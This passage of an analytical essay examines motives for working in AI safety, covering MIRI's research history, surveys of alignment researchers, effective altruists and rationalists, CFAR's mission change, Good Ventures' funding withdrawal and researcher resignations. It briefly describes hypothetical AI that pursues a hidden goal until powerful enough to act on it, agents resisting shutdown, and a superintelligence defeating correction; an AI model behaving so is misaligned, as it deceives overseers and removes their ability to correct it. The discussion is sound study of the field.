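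Even a mild preference for humanity's survival could decide a researcher's choice between two equally absorbing jobs. Strong interest in AI and mild concern about its dangers may be a common combination. The interest would explain why she works on intelligent machines at all, and the concern would explain why she works on their safety, even if it were too weak to make her give up a career she loved. It might not keep her in safety work if another company offered her a more interesting problem or twice the salary.

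Chance can also determine whether someone works on alignment. A student of logic who happened to attend a MIRI workshop before she met anyone from an AI company might work on alignment for years out of curiosity alone. Karnofsky would have been happy to have her, but he was counting on the problems being useful, and useful alignment problems can't always be separated from ordinary AI research.

Yudkowsky said that only about 10% of the work of building Friendly AI would go into giving it the right goals. The rest would go into building the other parts of the AI so that it kept those goals as it improved itself. Muehlhauser worried that someone could use MIRI's Friendly AI research to build an unsafe AI. A researcher who cared about safety would have a reason to keep such a result secret, even though someone who had worked on it for love of the problem would naturally want to share it.

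### Elegant problems, measurable problems and important ones

Curiosity can also lead a field to work on the wrong part of a problem. In the 1980s Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski invented a learning algorithm so elegant that they were convinced the brain must use it. By 2024 Hinton counted himself and Sejnowski among the young researchers who had held "crazy theories of how the brain works".

The 2013 conversation suggests that MIRI faced the same danger. Yudkowsky thought the Löbian obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He also found it plausible, though sad, that the work on it had revealed nothing about how agents reason about themselves. Steinhardt was much more excited about the problem of how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal that nobody had written down for it than about the obstacle. Yudkowsky could state problems of that kind, but none as crisp as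 the obstacle.

They then discussed how to build an agent that pursues a goal but does not stop a person from switching it off. Steinhardt considered the hard version important but thought researchers should solve other problems first. This sounded to Yudkowsky as though the problem was not yet defined precisely enough, but Steinhardt said that was not his objection. MIRI did not drop the problem. Demski and Garrabrant cite a 2015 paper on it by Soares and others and list it among the major open problems.

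An interest in deep problems can also make real ones look trivial. When Bostrom was preparing a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, he consulted Yudkowsky, who found the field's existing problems "just not very interesting or complicated". With some effort, Yudkowsky came up with the example of a bank whose software rejected applicants with typically black names, although the bank had prohibited the use of race in its decisions. By his own account, something very similar then happened. He still called the problem crude and basic, but the harm to rejected applicants does not depend on how deep the problem is.

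Other researchers have made a similar complaint about the field as a whole. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes AI safety researchers had made. Their answers varied, but one of the most common was that researchers had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Several people criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part.

MIRI's case is stronger than the complaint suggests. *Embedded Curiosities* argues that people have the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts will be in a bad position. It does not claim that an AI system's failure will trace back to a puzzle like the five-and-ten problem. It points out that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding anything. Developers have since trained capable language models without first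 solving MIRI's puzzles, which supports the critics. But they only partly understand how those models work, which is the situation MIRI feared.

Researchers who experiment on real models face a different temptation. They can watch a test score improve every week, and may come to care about it more than about what it is supposed to measure. Good results can also mislead. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose goal, unknown to its programmers, is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and after it has done so 10,000 times the programmers trust it. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that worked this way would be too badly designed to become that powerful. Even so, researchers could make the programmers' mistake by perfecting a test that today's models can fail but future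 models can pass without being safe.

### When AI solves the puzzle first

AI systems now do a growing share of research, including mathematics, and this tests curiosity as a motive. An impartial altruist should be pleased if an AI quickly solves her favourite problem, as long as she can trust the result, but someone who came for the pleasure of solving it herself loses part of her reason for doing the work.

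A researcher who enjoys solving alignment problems may find other pleasures if AI systems start solving them. People still play chess decades after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and understanding a proof that an AI has found can be a puzzle too. But alignment research has to be useful as well as enjoyable, and the useful work left for people may be less fun. Yudkowsky estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle had been about half the work. If AI systems take over the other half, people will still have to decide which questions are worth asking and check that an answer means what it seems to mean. AI systems will probably advance fastest on problems whose answers are easy to check, which are often the well-defined, measurable ones that curious people already preferred.

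Muehlhauser's case for technical work also weakens if AI supplies much of the intelligence. He wanted problems that would attract the most intelligent people in the world, but the field would then have less need for people drawn only by the intellectual challenge and more need for people who will read the hundredth log of an AI's behaviour as carefully as the first.

### Why enjoyment may still be needed

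However, duty alone may not keep anyone going. The essay on emotional motivation was written because some people are convinced that AI safety matters but do not feel moved to work on it. Hinton worked on neural networks through decades of ridicule, and a researcher working only out of obligation would probably have given up sooner. If two people care equally about AI risk, the one who also loves the problems is likely to last longer and notice more.

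MIRI adds that curiosity can improve the work. People who see a question only as a means to an end are tempted to rely on shaky premises because they want something solid to build on. Curiosity draws their attention to what they do not understand and encourages them to recheck their assumptions. Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about dutiful investigators, who stop once they feel they have done enough.

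This is a good reason to want curious people in alignment, but it works best when they don't choose their problems out of curiosity. A researcher could ask once or twice a year which problem matters most, and enjoy working on it the rest of the time. She would have to be willing to drop a problem she was enjoying, which Hinton, by his own account, was unwilling to do in 2015.

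## What surveys show about motives, and what they cannot show

Carlsmith and Hinton are prominent, and less famous people may have come to AI safety for other reasons. Surveys can reach hundreds of these people, but most surveys of rationalists, effective altruists and alignment researchers have asked about beliefs, personality and community membership. Readers have to infer motives from the answers.

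### Alignment researchers compared with effective altruists

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, made the most direct comparison by running separate surveys of about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), nearly all of them found the surveys through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. The company gave $40 to charity for each researcher with current grant funding, and for each effective altruist who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

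Respondents took a personality test and a questionnaire on moral values. The questionnaire scored them on compassion, traditionalism, and liberty, which here means valuing personal freedom and resisting government control.

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| **Compassion** | High | Significantly higher |
| **Liberty** | Lean towards it | Lean away from it |
| **Traditionalism** | Low | Low |
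| **Agreeableness** | About the same as the general population | Above the general population |
| **Sex** | 84% male | 60% male |
| **Age** | Mostly under 30 | Mostly over 30 |
| **Politically progressive** | About 55% | About 80% |

The effective altruists also rated how promising various causes were. On average, they rated AI risk below global health and animal welfare, though most called it "somewhat promising". They had expected other effective altruists to rate it highest.

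Alignment researchers scored lower on compassion than effective altruists, so something other than effective altruism may have drawn some of them to the field, such as curiosity or a felt duty to act on an argument. But there are more ordinary explanations for the difference. The researchers were much more likely to be men, and men score lower than women on agreeableness in most personality research. Engineers may also differ from charity workers whatever their reasons for choosing a job. The compassion scale is also a poor measure of impartial altruism, because a rather cold person can believe that everyone's welfare counts equally and act on it.

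A better comparison would be with machine learning engineers who do not work on safety. If alignment researchers turned out to be more compassionate than other engineers of the same age and sex, compassion might be what led them to safety work, even though they have less of it than effective altruists.

The liberty result has a further problem. AE Studio used a Mann–Whitney test, which takes every possible pair of one researcher and one effective altruist and counts the pairs in which the researcher scores higher. The full samples would give

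125 × 250 = 31,250 pairs

and if the groups were alike, the researcher would score higher in about half of them, or 15,625. For compassion the count was 8,349, or 27%. That is a clear difference, though many researchers were still more compassionate than many effective altruists. For liberty the count was 16,035, or 51%, which is about what chance would produce, yet AE Studio reports the difference as highly significant. Unless one of the numbers is a mistake, the test must have covered far fewer people than took the surveys, and in that case the gap in compassion is also smaller than 27% suggests. The data are public, so anyone who wants to rely on the liberty result can recalculate it.

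### Disputes over the two samples

The ranking of causes partly depends on how AE Studio divided people up. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 effective altruists put AI first, and that 200 of those 400 become technical alignment researchers. If the researchers are counted separately, only 25% of the remaining 800 put AI first, compared with 40% of the original 1,000.

David Moss, who works on a much larger regular survey of effective altruists, objected to the ranking for other reasons. In his data, AI risk came close to global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare among effective altruists as a whole, and the most engaged members favoured AI more strongly than the rest. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported on the 2022 round and a 2023 follow-up. They found that 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to longtermist causes, which include AI, and 13% only to causes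 that help people or animals now. Less engaged respondents leaned slightly the other way, by 31% to 26%.

AE Studio replied that its respondents were nearly all active in a cause, whereas Moss's included many people with looser ties to the movement. It also pointed out that Moss had asked how much priority each cause should get, while it had asked how promising each was. A person can call every cause promising. Moss answered that his respondents included more than 500 people who worked for EA organisations and about 800 who did direct work on a cause, and that both groups put AI and biosecurity first. He also thought "promising" might suggest a young cause with room to grow.

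Moss's argument is more convincing. AE Studio itself said that people deciding what to do should give his results more weight because he had a larger sample and asked more precise questions. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which covers the newest round, also supports him, placing AI level with global health and poverty at the top. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports roughly 1,850 respondents. Effective altruists clearly care enough about AI to have supplied many of the field's researchers, so AE Studio's ranking is weak evidence that the researchers came from elsewhere.

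Other readers doubted the sample of alignment researchers. One, who was unsure of being an alignment researcher, had seen the survey promoted in the chat group of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and had filled it in largely to earn the camp $40. The camp was the most popular choice of charity, with 37 of the 93 donations that AE Studio listed for the alignment survey. AE Studio replied that the camp had publicly appealed for funds and that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with it. But the same reader found in the data that about 75% of respondents who had never published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with 55% of those who had, so the results depend a good deal on who counts as a researcher.

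A commenter on LessWrong gave up on the survey because it was too long, and guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and didn't value their time highly. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding, about 75% had more than a year's experience, and the donation worked out at $160 an hour. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The reply shows that real researchers took part, but AE Studio listed an employer even if only one of its staff responded, so the list cannot show that the sample was representative.

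A more important bias here comes from recruiting on two forums, which misses AI safety workers who read neither site. These workers are the most likely to have entered the field without help from either movement. AE Studio also acknowledged that some alignment researchers were effective altruists. If the researchers who were not effective altruists had different motives, combining the two groups would have made the difference between the surveys look smaller than it was.

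### How many rationalists identify as effective altruists

An often repeated figure for the overlap between the two movements is that 21.7% of people in a 2016 survey of LessWrong and related sites (664 of 3,060) called themselves effective altruists. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four Politics* gives the original results as 665 yes and 1,030 no, so 39.2% of those who answered said yes. The lower figure seems to count everyone who skipped the question, or quit before reaching it, as a no.

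Later surveys offered a middle answer:

| Year | Question | Yes | Sorta | No | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | Do you identify as an effective altruist? | 39.2% | Not offered | 60.8% | 1,695 |
| **2023** | Are you a member of the EA community? | 28.2% | 34.7% | 37.1% | 542 |
| **2024** | Are you a member of the EA community? | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% | 265 |

The apparent fall after 2016 may come entirely from the change of question. Some people who would once have said yes probably chose "sorta", and identifying as an effective altruist is easier than belonging to the community. Even in 2016, only 18.4% said they took part in the community. Chance could easily produce the difference between 2023 and 2024 in samples of this size.

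There are no newer figures. The organiser opened another survey in December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January (*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, 2025). As of June 2026, LessWrong's list of survey posts, *Surveys*, still had no results from it.

The share also varies between groups of rationalists. In 2016 it was 38% among people active on LessWrong, 50% among those who attended its meetups and 59% in rationalist Facebook groups. Of 99 people who used the Effective Altruism Hub, a site for the movement's members, 13 did not call themselves effective altruists.

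Few LessWrong users first found the site through EA. In 2024, 5% said an EA site had referred them, compared with 22% who came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel about a Harry Potter trained in science, and 17% who came from Scott Alexander's blog. This is good evidence that people discover rationalism independently of EA, though some of the 13% referred by a friend may have heard about the site from someone in EA. It is much weaker evidence about motives for AI safety work, because a reader could find LessWrong through a novel, learn about EA there, and choose a career in AI safety for altruistic reasons.

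Rationalists also do not automatically rank AI as the greatest risk. In the 2016 survey, 17% of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic (22%) or nuclear war (21%).

### From forum users to AI safety workers

It would be easy to read the 2016 figure and conclude that about a fifth of AI safety workers are effective altruists. This would be a mistake even if 21.7% were the right figure for the forum, because effective altruists may be more or less likely than other users to work on AI safety. Take 1,000 forum users, of whom 217 are effective altruists. Let a be the fraction of those 217 who work on AI safety, and b the fraction of the other 783 who do. The share of effective altruists among the forum's AI safety workers is then

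217a ÷ (217a + 783b)

The values of a and b in this table are invented. The last column repeats the calculation with the corrected figure of 39.2%.

| Effective altruists in AI safety (a) | Other users in AI safety (b) | Share, if 21.7% of users are effective altruists | Share, if 39.2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 22% | 39% |
| 10% | 1% | 73% | 87% |

The answer could be almost anything, and correcting the figure for the forum makes less difference than not knowing a and b. One would also need to know how many AI safety workers use the forum and how many of the rest are effective altruists. If 40% used it and 73% of those were effective altruists, against 20% of everyone else, the overall share would be

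0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.41

Totals from a single survey do not show how much the EA and AI alignment communities overlap. In 2024, 69 people said they belonged to the EA community and 62 said they belonged to the AI alignment community. Anywhere from none to all of the 62 could have belonged to both. Someone with the individual answers could count the overlap, but a sample of 62 forum users would still be a poor guide to the field.

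Scott Alexander's survey of his blog's readers is much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took it and about 5,500 let him publish their answers. The highlights he selected cover subjects such as crime and architecture, and do not compare concern about AI between communities. A researcher could probably make that comparison from the public file, because his earlier surveys asked which communities readers belonged to, in much the same words as LessWrong's survey. The comparison would show whether rationalists outside EA worry about AI as much as those inside it, but not why any of them worry or whether they have done anything about it.

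Even a simple comparison of how worried two groups are can mislead if the surveys asked different questions. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, the organiser of the LessWrong survey compared Alexander's readers with a national sample of Americans and was startled to find the readers less worried about AI. The national survey had asked whether people feared that AI would take over many jobs, while Alexander had asked his readers for their opinion on existential risk.

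### Asking what persuaded people

A few organisations that recruit for AI safety have come closer to asking about motives. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several of their surveys. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, asked in early 2021 why respondents were not working on AI safety and what would help them. Academics mostly wanted reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs and internships. Recruiters can use these answers to identify obstacles but not motives, because someone with any of the four motives could want a reading list.

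The same survey shows how an unrepresentative sample can mislead. One of the people who ran it estimated, from the timing of the responses, that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. If the survey had asked how people first became interested in AI safety, YouTube would have looked like the main way people enter the field.

A commenter on the analysis mentioned an in-depth survey of 70 people on "what converted you" to concern about AI, and offered to share the results privately. That wording encourages people to name an argument, and someone who joined because a friend was hiring might name the one they now find most convincing. The question also covers only belief, which need not lead to a job in AI safety, as Field's respondents showed.

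Jamie E and Moss asked effective altruists whether they would have become involved in EA if it had supported different causes. Someone who would have joined anyway probably cares about doing good in general, while someone who would not may have joined for one cause, such as AI. Respondents can only guess what they would have done, but their answers are more direct evidence of motive than a label is.

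### Labels, overlaps and approved answers

Whether someone identifies as an effective altruist does not establish their motive, though readers of these surveys often treat it as if it did. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2017 Series Qualitative Comments Summary* reports that several respondents backed the principles of effective altruism (EA) but did not count themselves as part of the community, because they disagreed with some of its ideas or did not give to effective charities. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 62% leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, but only 26% said outright that they belonged to the EA community. Many of the respondents outside that 26% may still reason about their careers as an effective altruist would. Conversely, an effective altruist may have taken an alignment job because the problem was fun.

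Survey samples can also overlap. One person can be a LessWrong user, an effective altruist, a reader of Alexander's blog and an alignment researcher, and can answer a survey in each role. If four surveys agree, many of the same people may have answered them, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

People also tend to give answers their community approves of. Effective altruists may exaggerate their concern for strangers, and rationalists may exaggerate their love of truth. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 36% said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure, while 21% said they were very comfortable with calibration. The organiser refused to believe this result. People can test their calibration and see how often they were wrong, but they can easily think themselves brave without such a test.

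AE Studio's results suggest that this bias has limits. The effective altruists it surveyed expected more than 40% of their community to agree that longtermist causes should be EA's main focus, but only about 25% did. Many of them were evidently willing to give an answer they thought unpopular. But admitting to an unflattering motive is probably harder than admitting to an unpopular opinion, particularly for someone whose salary comes from donors who expect her to care about humanity.

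### A survey that could separate the motives

A better survey would begin with its sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw the people they will ask. They should list the staff of safety teams at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and university groups, together with independent researchers who hold grants, and then choose names at random from each group. They should write to people at work instead of advertising on forums, and pay them directly, so that nobody answers in order to help a favourite charity. If 10% of the field had a particular motive, 400 replies would be enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points:

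1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.029

Researchers would also need to survey 400 machine learning engineers who do not work on safety, matched to the safety workers by age, sex and training. Without this comparison group, they could find that most safety workers love hard problems and not notice that most engineers do too.

The questions could be these:

1. In what year did you first read LessWrong, first hear of EA, first worry about AI, and first work on AI safety?
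2. What led you to take your first job in the field?
3. Divide 100 points among curiosity, a duty to act on what you believe, concern for everyone, concern for yourself or people close to you, and pay or career. Do this once for why you joined and once for why you stay.
4. Would you have entered the field if you had never come across EA? What if you had never come across LessWrong?
5. Has an argument ever made you change something important in your life when the change helped nobody else, such as leaving a religion or selling an investment?
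6. Which job would you take from each of these ten pairs?

The matched engineers would answer the second and third questions about their own jobs and skip the fourth. Everyone should answer the second question before seeing the list in the third, because people who read a list think of reasons they wouldn't have come up with themselves. The fifth question tests whether people are willing to act on arguments in cases where altruism cannot be the explanation.

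The pairs of jobs are meant to keep respondents from giving the answers they think others approve of. Each job would have a randomly chosen salary, level of interest and number of lives saved, and the description would say whether someone equally good would take the job if the respondent refused. An impartial altruist should choose by the number of lives her own decision would save, and a curious person by how absorbing the problem is. Ten such choices would show how much each feature matters to respondents without asking them to describe their motives. The LessWrong organiser has already used random assignment in a small way, by giving people different questions depending on whether their birthday fell on an odd or an even date.

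Researchers could also protect people from embarrassment by giving half the sample four harmless reasons for taking a job and asking only how many were true of them. The other half would get the same four plus "I would have taken it even if it helped nobody". If the averages were 2.1 and 2.3, researchers could estimate that about 20% accepted the extra reason, without knowing which people did. With 200 people in each half and typical variation in the answers, however, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the field may be too small for this method.

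The researchers should decide before they start which results would count against a separate epistemic motive. Suppose that 60% of safety workers answered yes to the fifth question, compared with 30% of engineers who showed the same concern for others in their choices of jobs. The odds of a yes would then be 3.5 times as high among the safety workers:

(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 3.5

A ratio well above 1 would suggest that willingness to act on arguments helps bring people into the field, even if they also need some altruism, while a ratio close to 1 would suggest that it adds nothing. If there were no real difference between the groups, samples of 400 people each would usually give a ratio between about 0.74 and 1.35. If the ratio fell in that range, and fewer than 5% of safety workers gave most of their points to curiosity and duty as reasons for joining, the case for a separate epistemic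 motive would be very weak. It would be weaker still if hardly anyone accepted saving fewer lives in exchange for a more interesting job.

Combining the dates with the reasons for joining would keep independence from EA apart from independence from altruism:

| | Mainly concern for others | Mainly curiosity or duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Joined before hearing of EA** | Independent of EA, but still altruistic | Independent of both |
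| **Heard of EA first** | Possibly EA's influence | Not mainly altruistic, though EA may have pointed out the problem |

People who already work in the field may have forgotten why they joined, or learned from colleagues which reasons sound good. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking applicants to training programmes the same questions, then checking five years later who had entered the field and who had stayed. The applicants would need to know that selectors could not see their answers, or they would describe whatever motive they thought the selectors wanted.

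## Whether people and organisations act on these ideals

People can say in a survey that they love truth without giving anything up for it. Better evidence comes from cases in which accuracy or candour threatened something else people wanted, such as influence, money or a good reputation. Several organisations close to the rationalist community have faced such choices since 2016, and the people involved argued publicly about their reasons.

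### CFAR gives up cause neutrality

For its first four years, CFAR presented its workshops as neutral between causes. In December 2016 its co-founder Anna Salamon announced that it would focus on people working on existential risk, especially AI safety. She thought progress in AI safety depended less on how many people endorsed it than on how well they reasoned, alone and together. Her slogan, "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", refers to the Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts. CFAR wanted to improve the accuracy of a few people rather than spread a popular message.

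One reader pointed out that better forecasters have lower Brier scores, so nobody should want to boost them. He also noted that the score handles small probabilities badly. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million. Their scores are

(1 − 0.01)² = 0.980 and (1 − 0.000001)² = 0.999998

which hardly differ, although the second forecaster was far more confidently wrong. This is a real weakness for anyone studying existential risk, where it matters a great deal whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or one in a million.

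CFAR's cause neutrality had helped recruitment. One commenter said people came to the Bay Area for the rationality and stayed for existential risk, and another had attended a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Several people who agreed with Salamon about AI therefore urged her to stay neutral to avoid putting off newcomers, but she refused. She also admitted that she had handled the matter badly with Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, and blamed her own poor planning. At least two donors said they would stop giving, though their donations were modest.

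The main objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first camps. He argued that if the staff spend their working days and evenings with people who worry about AI, they will be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that support that worry, and will miss techniques that other sorts of people would have found. He also thought they would struggle to notice failure, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes a workshop prevented in the way a campaigner against nuclear proliferation can count the warheads she has secured. He would have welcomed special seminars for AI researchers alongside the general ones.

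A defender replied that people can make bolder plans together when each knows the others are committed to the same goal. Another credited CFAR's workshops with helping to bring about a conference that won Elon Musk's support for AI safety, but CFAR was officially neutral at the time, so this example supports the old policy. Salamon promised that CFAR would give students the information they would want, even if it might lead them to what she considered the wrong conclusion, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers on any side. This promise protects students from a biased selection of facts, but it does less to address the lawyer's worry, because a teacher can honestly share every method she knows and still never meet the people who would have taught her a better one.

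Later that month, in an online discussion started by Zolayvar (2016), Salamon described the purpose she had in mind as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she had not yet worked out how to say it clearly. One reading that avoids the apparent contradiction is that people reason best when they want the true answer more than any particular answer, so an organisation that wants humanity to survive has a reason to train people who care about truth.

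On this reading, Salamon's ultimate goal was humanity's survival, and truth-seeking was a means to it that works only if people seek truth for its own sake. CFAR's change of mission is therefore evidence that altruism was the motive and that epistemic values shaped the method. Social ties could also explain the change, since CFAR shared staff and office space with MIRI. Her openness about the change is better evidence that she valued candour, because saying less about it would have kept the donors and the newcomers.

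### A donor withdraws from rationalist projects

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of small areas, together less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones for a while. It did not list the areas, but grantees and forum readers worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the moral status of digital minds, and projects connected with the rationalist community. One of the organisations affected was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

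Moskovitz complained in a long exchange on the EA Forum that readers kept reducing his reasons to public relations. He said that every area he funded took attention and energy, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did with his money. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. Critics had recently attacked a conference at Lightcone's venue for hosting speakers they considered racist. He had come to see rationalist openness as something like a purity test that admitted people with fringe opinions as long as at least one of their unpopular views was true. He hoped that other donors would take over the work he was leaving.

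Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, answered that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions, not just narrowed its priorities. He argued that anyone who thinks for long about a subject as complicated as AI risk will reach some conclusions that other people find shocking, and that a funder who penalises such conclusions will drive away honest thinkers. He wanted donors to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk. He also defended what rationalists call decoupling, which means judging what a person says on one topic separately from their opinions on others, and denied that it amounts to welcoming everyone.

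Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologised to grantees for the surprise and said that Good Ventures had made the decision. He accepted that his staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants through Open Philanthropy, though he would not call the change huge. When two podcasters later interviewed Habryka about the dispute, Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode and sent a written reply instead.

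In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again. It also agreed to consider, case by case, some grants for right-of-centre AI policy and for research on the long-term future. The update did not mention rationalist projects. Open Philanthropy, which had been looking for more donors, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz was unusually frank about not putting impact first. He preferred to leave "potential value on the table" and no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it did more good than harm. A pure impartial altruist would have kept funding it, unless he thought the strain would make him a worse donor. Moskovitz seems to have acted partly from personal integrity, which is a principle but not an epistemic one.

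Habryka's conduct fits a commitment to open argument, since he defended unpopular speech to the field's largest donor and told him that his grants as a whole were probably bad for the world. But he was also defending his own organisation, and he had less to lose by speaking because Good Ventures had already made its decision. The debate also made Moskovitz less open. He decided to explain less after concluding that readers used each explanation as material for the next attack.

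### MIRI chooses blunt language

MIRI was not always open with the public. In 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared the results might speed up dangerous AI. By the start of 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they prioritised policy and public communication. That year they aimed to persuade the major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide, and they promised to state this aim directly.

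In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Opponents have quoted that line ever since to portray him as an extremist, and a writer who cared mainly about his reputation would have cut it. Most campaigners asked for less. The one-sentence statement that AI scientists signed that May called only for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hundreds of prominent people could agree to it because it left open what governments should do.

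In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems but cannot write in the goals they want. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to differ from its training in equally surprising ways. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would take resources that people need to live, and that nobody would get a second try because it could defeat any attempt to correct it. They conclude that governments must prevent anyone from building one with methods like today's.

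The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is candid because Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conclusion, and softer wording would have misled readers about their view. The same title would have been misleading from the typical respondent to the February 2026 summit survey, who put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty could still be badly calibrated. The philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, both took the danger seriously but criticised the argument's reliance on a sudden leap in what AI can do. MacAskill also thought it depended too much on the analogy with evolution.

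MIRI may also have chosen blunt language because it expected bluntness to work. Soares argued in 2025 that politicians respond better to people who state the danger without embarrassment, since apologetic speakers seem not to believe what they are saying. If he is right, MIRI lost nothing by being candid. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts to give their own views rather than defer to others. Some of them thought that the community had put people off with weird or extreme claims, in which case candour did lose MIRI support.

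MIRI could run an experiment in which it randomly sends officials either the blunt message or a milder one and sees which makes them more likely to act. If the milder one worked better and MIRI kept using the blunt one, its leaders would clearly value candour above influence. Until then, its bluntness could come from a duty of honesty or from an altruistic judgment that bluntness works best. It could also come from despair, because people who think every other approach has failed lose little by speaking their minds.

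### Leaving an AI company, and staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff did not understand what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff did, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

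Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up the first shares he would have received after six. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

Two colleagues agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

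Some sceptics dismiss such warnings as marketing, because claiming that a product could end humanity makes it sound powerful. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon denies this, and the shares he lost make marketing an unlikely motive in his case. That motive is harder to rule out for people who stay. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an employee who tells investors that the company has no plan for its central problem takes some risk with his career.

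Other public acts involve much less personal risk. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing The Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and the chief scientists of several companies. The name of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was missing at first but appeared later. An employee who signs after most of her company's founders have done so risks very little, so her signature reveals less about her than a resignation would.

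In October Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, one of which Carlsmith had joined the year before. The two could share the same values and the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about this. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 20%. One thinks that her work makes the company's models safer and that someone less careful would replace her if she left. The other thinks her reputation helps the company recruit and reassure regulators. If the first stays and the second leaves, both can be acting on arguments they cannot refute.

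High pay makes it harder to tell why AI researchers stay in their jobs. The writer Jasmine Sun, whose work Qureshi describes, attended their parties and conferences and interviewed them off the record. She found researchers who thought their technology might kill everyone but were building it anyway. They may believe they are doing good or that someone else would build it regardless, and they are also very well paid. Any of these alone could be enough to keep them working, and researchers have an obvious reason to mention pay less often than the other two.

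Coxon's resignation suggests that he felt a duty to act on his beliefs, since he complained that people at Anthropic understood the danger and carried on. His reference to "our lives" also suggests concern for others, and even for himself. None of his reasons depends on rationalism or effective altruism. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers him genuine and well-intentioned but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

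### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Dramatic choices are rare, and a community's routine work may be better evidence of what it values. In a 2024 study of AI safety as an epistemic community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that how the community recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other.

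Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about AI and the future, and decides that she can do the most good by reducing the risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people follow much the same path. If so, this is evidence for altruism as a motive, because the student wanted to do good before she met the community. The forums gave her the argument for reducing AI risk and introduced her to people who already accepted it.

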